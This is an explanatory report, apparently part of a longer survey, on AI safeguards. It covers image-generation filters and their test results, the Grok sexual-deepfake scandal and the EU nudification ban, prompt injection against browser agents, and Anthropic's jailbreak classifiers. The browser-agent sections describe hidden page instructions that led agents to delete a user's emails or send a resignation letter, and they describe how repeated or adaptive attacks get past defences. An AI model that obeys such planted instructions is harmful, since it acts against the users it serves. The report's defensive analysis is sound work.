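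OpenAI tuned this classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it correctly identified 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but 20% of the images it labelled as realistic pictures of children were something else. It also mislabelled more than a fifth of the realistic pictures of adults. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier could mistake younger-looking adults for children, which would have prevented them from editing pictures of themselves.

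More than a quarter of the test images were realistic pictures of children. If 10% of uploads showed children and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, only about 54% of its "child" labels would be correct.

OpenAI had tried to block every picture of a public figure in DALL-E, but it let the new generator depict adult public figures, subject to the same rules on sexual, violent and hateful content as edits of uploaded photographs. The change permitted satire and educational pictures that the old rule had prevented. Public figures could opt out, and OpenAI tried to block realistic images of public figures who were minors. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that the staff of AI companies should not decide what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. OpenAI was stricter about art and made the generator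 refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

### The layers in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI released a more realistic image generator in April 2026. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes guardrails at three stages. Classifiers assess the request before it reaches the generator, and ChatGPT refuses if they find a violation. A monitor, again a model trained to reason about the rules, then checks all the text and images going into the generator. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

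To test these layers, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then worked out which forbidden images each layer would have caught. ChatGPT has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
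| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both the request check and the image check | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the request check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The two checks together caught 96.1% of the forbidden images in instant mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. Yet forbidden images got through in almost the same share of all attempts, about 0.9% in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so it made far fewer forbidden images, but those it did make were harder for the checks to catch.

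The prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce far fewer forbidden images. But a forbidden image that both the monitor and the grader missed would count as safe. The card also combines many kinds of forbidden content and does not separate edits of uploaded photographs from images made from text alone, so a developer could match these scores and still have weak safeguards on photo editing.

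The card also does not report how many harmless requests the new system blocked. The over-refusal rates from March 2025 are for an older generator with older filters.

The generator can also draw diagrams accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess such pictures, and the expert judged a few accurate enough to help. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and made the monitor apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

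### What a check on the finished image can catch

A filter on the request has to predict what the generator will draw. A request to change a person's clothes may not specify how much the new ones should cover, and the generator fills in that detail. A check on the finished picture, like an output filter for text, doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. In OpenAI's tests, 19% of the forbidden images in instant mode and 40% in thinking mode were caught only by the image check.

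The finished image can still leave out facts the checker needs. A realistic picture of a politician at a meeting looks harmless unless the checker knows that the user asked for a fake. Such cases may explain some of the 109 forbidden images across both modes that only the request check caught. Neither check can establish whether the person in the photograph agreed to the edit.

Whether an edit is harmful can also depend on the uploaded photograph. A request to change someone's outfit is routine for a model in a shop's catalogue but may be abusive for a schoolchild. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the next version, describes an added check that analyses the photograph and the request together to detect malicious edits.

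On a new set of difficult prompts, the main 2.5 model let through forbidden images in 1.09% of cases and Images 2.0 in 1.64%. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The rate for Images 2.0 is nearly double the rate in its system card, probably because OpenAI used different prompts.

OpenAI's results by category show that the filters matter much more for sexual prompts than for political ones. The main 2.5 model produced a safe picture for 90.4% of the political prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual prompts. The filters blocked another 89.1% of the sexual prompts. Without the filters, most of the sexual prompts in the test would therefore produce a forbidden image. The card for 2.5 gives no over-refusal rate either.

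### Detecting abuse images of children

OpenAI also scans uploads for child sexual abuse material. For GPT-4o's image generator, it used software from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to compare uploads with known abuse images. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches, banned the account and reported the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. It also used a Thorn classifier to look for new abuse images, which matching can't find. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* reports the same scanning when users upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT to describe them.

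On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its own classifier, developed with NCMEC, as reported in The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. The classifier gives each image a risk score so that human reviewers can examine the most worrying ones first. It also indicates whether AI may have made them. OpenAI offers it free to organisations it has vetted, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

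In OpenAI's early tests, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the existing system but found roughly the same number of abusive ones. This suggests that it is better at identifying abuse, rather than just applying a higher threshold. The results also fit OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be correct.

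In a test on images from real use, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If the 48% reduction also applied to those images, the older system would have been right about 37% of the time. All these figures come from OpenAI, and outside researchers would need access to the classifier to check them.

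A person makes the final decision about those images, but OpenAI also introduced an automatic penalty in ChatGPT. When OpenAI's systems flag an attempt to obtain sexual material involving children, ChatGPT deletes the conversation, shows a warning with sources of help and suspends the user for 24 hours. A mistaken flag would lock an innocent user out of all of ChatGPT for a day. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account and inform the police.

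### Grok on X

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, which draws on the news agency AFP. Some people used it to partly or completely remove the clothes of others in photographs without their consent.

Grok could also post its pictures directly on X, where the person's friends and colleagues might see them. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reported that researchers considered the scale unprecedented because the image generator was attached to a social network. Some of the people affected said X had not answered their complaints and had left the images online.

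The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. It estimated that people used Grok to make about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* gives both totals without the sampling method or a margin of error, so they are best treated as approximate.

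Another study helps to judge how plausible the totals are. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, which made up 85% of the account's images. The five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. CCDH's estimate is equivalent to about 11,000 an hour. Both studies found abuse on a very large scale, and the gap between them is not surprising because they covered different periods and may have defined a sexualised image differently.

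The number of children is less certain. AI Forensics, a non-profit group in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in "minimal attire" in over half of them. About 2% of those people appeared to be minors (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). CCDH's figures imply a share of about 0.8%. Applying the 2% to CCDH's total would give 60,000 images instead of 23,000, although the groups may not have counted the same kinds of picture. Age is also easy to misjudge from an image. A count of images can't establish how many of the adults were real people or had agreed to the edit.

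### The restrictions of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Grok account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. X had subscribers' card details, which could in theory make it easier to trace anyone who misused the feature. X told Nolan that it was "looking into" the new restrictions, and xAI sent an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies." Musk had earlier promised that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

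The paywall removed the feature for most users, including those who wanted it for harmless edits such as repairing an old portrait or putting a dog in a party hat. Subscribers could still make harmful edits, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, objected that people could give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing an offender does not prevent the image from being made. A woman who had been targeted said many of the accounts involved were already verified.

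Indonesia blocked Grok entirely on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. A national block prevents harmful edits through the official service, but it also stops people from using Grok for ordinary tasks such as answering questions.

X announced narrower restrictions on 14 January. It said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying subscribers. X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, through either the Grok account or Grok inside X, in countries where such images are illegal. Image creation and editing remained limited to subscribers.

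Unlike the paywall, these measures addressed the content of the images, but they still could not take account of whether the person pictured had consented. X's wording could be read to cover edits to pictures of people already wearing swimwear, as well as edits that put them in it. On that reading, a subscriber could no longer retouch a photograph of herself at the beach, and a swimwear shop could no longer change the background of a catalogue picture. The block by country would also allow a request in one country and refuse it in another, though people could share the resulting image across borders.

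As Kapoor reports it, the statement does not specify whether X checks the request, the finished image or both, and it gives no failure rates comparable with OpenAI's.

### What Grok still produced

The January statement announcing the restrictions mentions the Grok account and Grok inside X, but not Grok's own website, Grok.com. In June 2026, the magazine *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on that website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*. Some of the images may date from before the restrictions, but the website was still hosting them. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

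The news agency Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when the user stated that those people had not consented, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. The article does not identify which Grok product Reuters tested or when, so the result can't establish whether the block on X itself failed. It does indicate a basic weakness in the guardrails, because the request disclosed the lack of consent, information that a filter normally lacks.

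X later added a switch that lets people stop Grok from changing the pictures they upload. According to Engadget, it blocks only edits that another user requests by tagging Grok in a reply to the post, and other ways of editing the picture still work. The switch has no effect on a copy that someone else uploads, and a person who never uses X can't turn it on.

### Investigations and liability

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok that month. California's attorney general announced an investigation in January, and regulators in India, Malaysia and France also opened inquiries.

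The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok on 8 January. It later investigated X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The outcome was still pending on 3 December 2026, when Suzanne Vergnolle published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had submitted assessed Grok. One of the reports described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

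Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its risk assessment because Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave a risky feature out of its assessment by treating it as a separate service. She also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. She writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 abuse images of children, but that number is CCDH's estimate, not a confirmed minimum.

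In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. But when a user asks Grok to edit a picture, xAI's model makes the image. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told *Fortune* that liability for AI-generated images was unclear and that the laws on child sexual abuse material posed the largest potential risk. Musk's rocket company SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in documents for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

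### The EU ban

The Grok case also led the EU to ban AI "nudification". Members of the European Parliament had pushed for a ban since the scandal began and refused to agree to a wider revision of the EU's AI Act without one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The EU adopted the revision on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

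It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, and systems that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexual activity without consent. The law covers images, video and audio. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* sets out what the negotiators agreed to prohibit:

- putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such material;
- putting a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent its creation;
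- using a system for the purpose of creating it.

The rule on safety measures matters most for general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Grok. In the EU, a company can sell an image editor that could produce a forbidden picture only if it makes reasonable efforts to prevent that. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards.

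It is less clear how well the safeguards must work. The filters on Images 2.0 missed 3.9% of the forbidden images in one test and 12.5% in another, so a regulator could reach different conclusions about the product depending on which figure it used. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). A filter can't detect consent from a photograph, so a company has two obvious options. It can ask for proof, which means collecting sensitive information about the people shown, or it can refuse every sexual image of an identifiable person, which also prevents consenting adults from making pictures of themselves. Many companies will probably choose the second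 option because it is simpler.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies whose systems were on the market before August 2026 also had until December to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. OpenAI already adds such marks to its pictures, along with an invisible watermark. These marks can help an investigator trace a picture after it has spread, but they don't stop anyone from making it.

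Some critics of the ban accept that the harm is real but object to how the EU responded. The digital-rights group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the new prohibitions and bypassed the AI Act's existing procedure for adding them. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are more useful than vigorously enforcing the Digital Services Act, which already applied to X when the Grok scandal began.

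Websites built for nudification are harder to control, because their operators have no commercial reason to install guardrails. Nine of the ten most popular ones were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

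## Browser agents: instructions planted in what the model reads

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. Anthropic began testing one, an extension called Claude in Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent mode does similar work. People can ask these agents to arrange meetings, answer emails, file expense claims or fill in forms on old company systems that other software can't connect to.

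The attacker may be whoever wrote the page a browser agent is reading, while the agent's user may be honest. OpenAI and X, by contrast, designed their image guardrails mainly to stop users who wanted forbidden pictures.

### How an agent reads and acts

A browser agent works in a loop. The model requests the contents of a page from the browser and receives text, a screenshot or both. It then chooses an action, such as clicking a link or typing in a box, and the browser carries it out. The model reads the resulting page and chooses again, until it judges that the task is finished. Claude in Chrome works inside the user's own browser with the user's existing logins, so it can open private pages such as the user's inbox.

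A browser agent may send an email or delete a file before the user can intervene, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. In a November 2025 account, Anthropic gives two reasons why browsers increase the risk of prompt injection. Attackers can hide instructions in any page, advertisement or embedded document, and an agent that obeys them can take many kinds of action. One public page containing such instructions can affect every agent that reads it, so attackers don't need to choose a victim.

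Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle with good reviews for less than £40. The agent opens a shop's website and reads the search results. One seller has hidden a line in its product description, in white text on a white background, telling AI shopping assistants to choose its kettle. A person wouldn't see the line, but the model receives it along with the prices and reviews.

If the model treats the line as advertising, it compares the kettles and picks the best one, which costs £29 from another seller. If it treats the line as an instruction, it clicks on the £38 kettle. The next page shows that kettle in the basket, which is consistent with the model's last action, so it continues to the checkout. The user gets a kettle within budget and may never find out that the agent passed over a better one.

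The same mistake can do much more damage in an inbox. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a test in which a malicious email claimed that the user's emails needed to be deleted for security reasons. Claude deleted them without asking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

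### Why a content filter is not enough

The line about the kettle is an attack because of who wrote it and whom it is meant to control. A filter for forbidden content would miss it, since sellers routinely ask people to choose their products. The filter also can't simply block actions such as deleting emails, forwarding documents or even resigning, because users sometimes have good reasons to take them.

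The model has no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the page in one stream, with screenshots converted into numbers as described in the section on GPT-4V. Developers can label each part and train the model to give less weight to instructions from web pages, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. A programmer can pass a customer's name to a database so that the database never runs it as a command, but language models have no equivalent barrier between instructions and data.

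An agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads. An expense form may tell it to enter dates in a certain format, and a user may ask it to follow the steps in an online manual. An agent that refused to do either would be safe from many attacks but not very useful.

### Anthropic's results from 2025 to 2026

For the pilot, Anthropic tested its agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new guardrails reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. In a separate test of four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in form fields or tab titles, the guardrails reduced the rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, in which the agent takes most steps without asking the user for approval.

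The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection, but noted that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode.

Anthropic has since changed both the model and the test several times. The table shows the main results for browser use. The "model alone" column shows results without the guardrails that operate outside the model.

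| Test | Model | Attack success rate, model alone | With added guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases | Pilot version of Claude in Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026: 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
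| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

The July 2026 figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports results with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason before it acts. The table shows the results with extended thinking. The setting had no consistent effect. Without it, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 17.8% in the browser but rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in a separate coding test.

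The table does not show one continuous trend, because the July attacks were harder. The clearest evidence comes from Opus 4.5, which Anthropic tested twice. With the best guardrails available in November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded in the November test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% succeeded in a later test, which used newer attacks from professional red-teamers. For that test, Anthropic also switched on extended thinking and replaced the program that graded the results. The new grader produced fewer false positives, which should have lowered the measured rate, so the harder attacks probably account for much of the twelvefold increase.

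By then, no attack in the test Anthropic had developed for the pilot succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without additional guardrails, so Anthropic retired the test as too easy. This is good evidence that the models had improved, because some of these attacks used to succeed. But Anthropic had also trained its models on a growing collection of attacks, so some of the improvement may not extend to new kinds of attack.

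More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting planted instructions. Without guardrails, attacks on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. With the company's strongest guardrails switched on, no attack succeeded against either model.

Those guardrails, which Anthropic calls auto mode, stopped every attack on three of the four models in the July test and all but one of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8. But the test's 129 environments are a small sample of the web. Even if they were a random sample of attacks, zero failures would be consistent at 95% confidence with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Anthropic does not say whether the red-teamers could refine their attacks with auto mode switched on. Attacks on Fable 5 had a 0.3% success rate with the same kind of guardrails, and Anthropic checked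 that the successful ones all involved low-severity scenarios.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for its next flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In separate tests where users openly asked for harmful actions, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A model can therefore get better at resisting prompt injection without getting better at refusing harmful requests from users.

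### What repeated attempts do to the rate

An attacker who can try many versions of a planted instruction needs only one to work. When the security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

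If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 more than 99% of the time. The measured rate after 100 attempts was much lower, which suggests that the model resisted some attack scenarios almost completely and was weak in others, a difference that an average rate doesn't show. Persistent attackers will look for the weak scenarios, so the share of scenarios they can eventually break may matter more to them than the share of attempts that succeed.

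In the July browser test, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without additional guardrails, but at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments (8.5%). For Opus 4.8, the figures were 31.5% of attempts and 63% of environments.

Results also depend on the type of task. The technology news site VentureBeat compared figures that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional guardrails and 57.1% with them.

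Opus 5 did far better in a similar test of graphical computer use, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. But the attacker succeeded in one scenario, both with and without Anthropic's scan for planted instructions. This test did not include auto mode, so it doesn't contradict the 0% result in the browser. It shows that a scan can leave a weakness in place even when very few attempts succeed.

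Smaller models matter too, because companies often choose them for quick, repetitive work. In October 2026 Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, which resisted adaptive attackers in coding and computer use about as well as the company's best models. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was again in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

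### OpenAI's agent and comparisons between companies

To find weaknesses in Atlas, OpenAI trains a language model to attack it, rewarding the model when an attack succeeds. The attacker model proposes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the instruction, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

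OpenAI reports that this attacker can draw the agent into harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies human red-teamers had missed. The company then trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks and gave it to all Atlas users in December 2025. Outsiders can't judge how much the update helped, because the announcement contains no attack success rate and, according to Tech Digest, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the changes had measurably reduced successful attacks.

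OpenAI publishes more figures for its models than for Atlas, but the model figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat contrasts an OpenAI robustness score of 0.963 with the 31.5% attack success rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. OpenAI's score measures resistance to known attacks through one route, while Anthropic's rate measures how often attacks worked across 129 browser environments. The 3.7% failure rate implied by OpenAI's score is therefore not comparable to Anthropic's 31.5%. VentureBeat also found that Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but gave no figure.

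Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark is the nearest thing to a neutral comparison. The firm built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Participants in a public competition searched 28 scenarios for attacks that could lead an agent to leak private data, destroy files or move money. Anthropic's version of the test uses 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, as Anthropic reported in July 2026.

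| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional guardrails, but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include additional guardrails. This would tend to help the competitors, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic ran the comparison, and a company that has studied similar attacks closely may have an advantage. The benchmark also covers coding and other tools, so it doesn't give a separate rate for browsing.

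OpenAI reported 8.5% for its later GPT-6 Astra, well below the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a larger selection of attacks, so part of the difference may come from the test. For the same reason, the results don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

### What the guardrails do and what they cost

Developers start by training the model. Anthropic places planted instructions in simulated web pages and rewards the model when it identifies them and refuses to obey. This adds no delay for the user and still works if the other guardrails fail. But a model may also learn to distrust harmless instructions, and stop halfway through a form when it reads an instruction to click "next".

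Anthropic also scans what the model reads. Its probes, a type of classifier, check each page or email for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Unlike the classifiers that detect requests for dangerous knowledge, they look for text meant to take control of the agent. When a probe finds such text, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. A probe might well catch the hidden line about the kettle, because ordinary product descriptions don't address AI assistants. A helpful page written for AI agents could trigger a false alarm, which would interrupt the task.

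The benefit of scanning has varied widely. In the November 2025 test, Anthropic's original safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Against the stronger attacks Anthropic used later, the November probes reduced it only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

Auto mode adds a classifier that compares the agent's next action with the user's original request before the agent opens a new website or enters text, and blocks the action if the two don't match. It can catch an attack that the probes miss, because forwarding tax documents has nothing to do with summarising an inbox, however the attacker worded the instruction. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both checks to succeed. Attacks that resemble the user's own task could still have a good chance, since buying the £38 kettle may look legitimate when the user did ask for a kettle.

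According to Anthropic's help page, the action check can see the latest screenshot, and the company can keep a copy in its record of the check. That screenshot might show a private email or a medical appointment. The check can also block a legitimate action when the user's request was vague. Anthropic's announcement of the general release gives detailed attack success rates but no figure for legitimate actions blocked, so users can't tell how much work they lose to these blocks.

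Some restrictions do not depend on detecting an attack. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from several categories of websites, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Blocking a bank's website stops a planted instruction from making the agent empty the user's account, but it also stops the agent from paying a bill there for the user. Anthropic also advised people to avoid using it on sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information. These limits left the agent with less sensitive work, although help with an insurance claim or a tax form might have saved users more time.

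Users can also grant or revoke access to individual websites, and companies can limit the extension to a list of approved sites. These controls suit an employee who uses the same three internal systems every day, but are less practical for someone comparing holidays across dozens of unfamiliar sites.

Confirmation prompts let the user reject an action before the agent takes it. Claude in Chrome asked for approval before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data, and Atlas asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. A prompt would probably have stopped the resignation letter, since a user expecting an out-of-office reply would notice the difference. It might not have helped with the kettle, because a user asked to approve a £38 purchase within budget would have no reason to object.

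Frequent approval prompts also defeat much of the purpose of an agent, since approving every click may save the user little work. A user who has approved twenty harmless steps may not read the next one carefully. Anthropic has moved away from frequent prompts, and the version of Claude in Chrome now available on every paid plan automatically approves actions that it classifies as safe, though users can return to manual approval. Something close to the autonomous operation that Willison criticised in 2025 is therefore now normal, but attacks succeed much less often.

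Fortune (2025) described two restricted modes in OpenAI's Atlas browser when it launched. In logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's account credentials, so a planted instruction can't make it open the user's inbox through a saved login. The agent can still compare prices in this mode, but it can't answer the user's emails. Watch Mode is meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites, so the user saves less time by delegating the task.

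OpenAI also recommends giving the agent narrow instructions. If a user asks it to review emails and take "whatever action is needed," a planted instruction can much more easily look like part of the job. Writing a precise request takes more effort, and the user has to know in advance what the agent will need to do.

### Whether the weakness can be removed

After Opus 5's results, some observers suggested that the problem might be nearly solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* pointed to the 0% attack success rate in the browser test, which the model achieved only with auto mode on. Another reason for optimism is that Sonnet 5 resisted about 99% of the red-teamers' attempts without additional guardrails, and attacks that once worked on almost a quarter of tries no longer worked at all. An agent also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Most companies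 consider email worth the risk, even though people sometimes fall for fraudulent messages.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve it. Brave, a browser maker that had found a flaw in a competitor's AI browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection", and it still described the problem as a moving target after reporting the much better results of 2026.

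Attackers adapt to defences, which is the main reason for caution. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, and cites research by Nasr and colleagues in which stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection. The company argues that its own tests are in some ways harsher than reality, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt. But real attackers can reach many people at once. If a million agents read a page containing planted instructions and 0.08% followed them, 800 users would be affected.

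The evidence suggests that developers can make these attacks much rarer, but not that they have removed the underlying weakness. No test can cover instructions that nobody has thought of yet, and the model still reads commands and data in the same stream. Some defences therefore try to limit the influence of untrusted material. Microsoft, for example, isolates this material from the rest of what the model reads with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

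Developers can also limit the harm an agent can do after it obeys an attacker. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions for the user. A developer can take away the private data, as logged-out mode largely does, or allow the agent to read but not to act. Either restriction would protect users even from an attack that every classifier missed, but an agent that answers someone's email needs to both read private data and act.

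## Filters trained from written rules: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

When someone asks a chatbot about dangerous chemistry, the harm lies in the answer, so a developer can't limit it by taking away logins or the power to act, as it can with a hijacked browser agent. For such questions Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters it trains from written rules. The company described the first version in early 2025 and, in 2026, a version that uses much less compute. Both guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

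The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a whole class of forbidden requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a beginner who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were correct. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be little use to such a person, but if it works on nearly all of them, the effect is the same as removing the guardrails.

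### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic begins by writing a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow and forbid. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The published rules on chemical weapons forbid help with obtaining, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of allowed subjects is much longer and includes common medicines, the chemistry of baking, the colours of fireworks and school laboratory work.

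The allowed list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up farm production and developing a release system for a computer program. These entries share words with the forbidden list, so they probably help the classifier learn to judge text by meaning instead of vocabulary. The allowed list also includes counterfeiting money and writing computer viruses, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons and leaves other crimes to other guardrails. The classifier's score therefore doesn't measure how well Claude resists requests for help with fraud.

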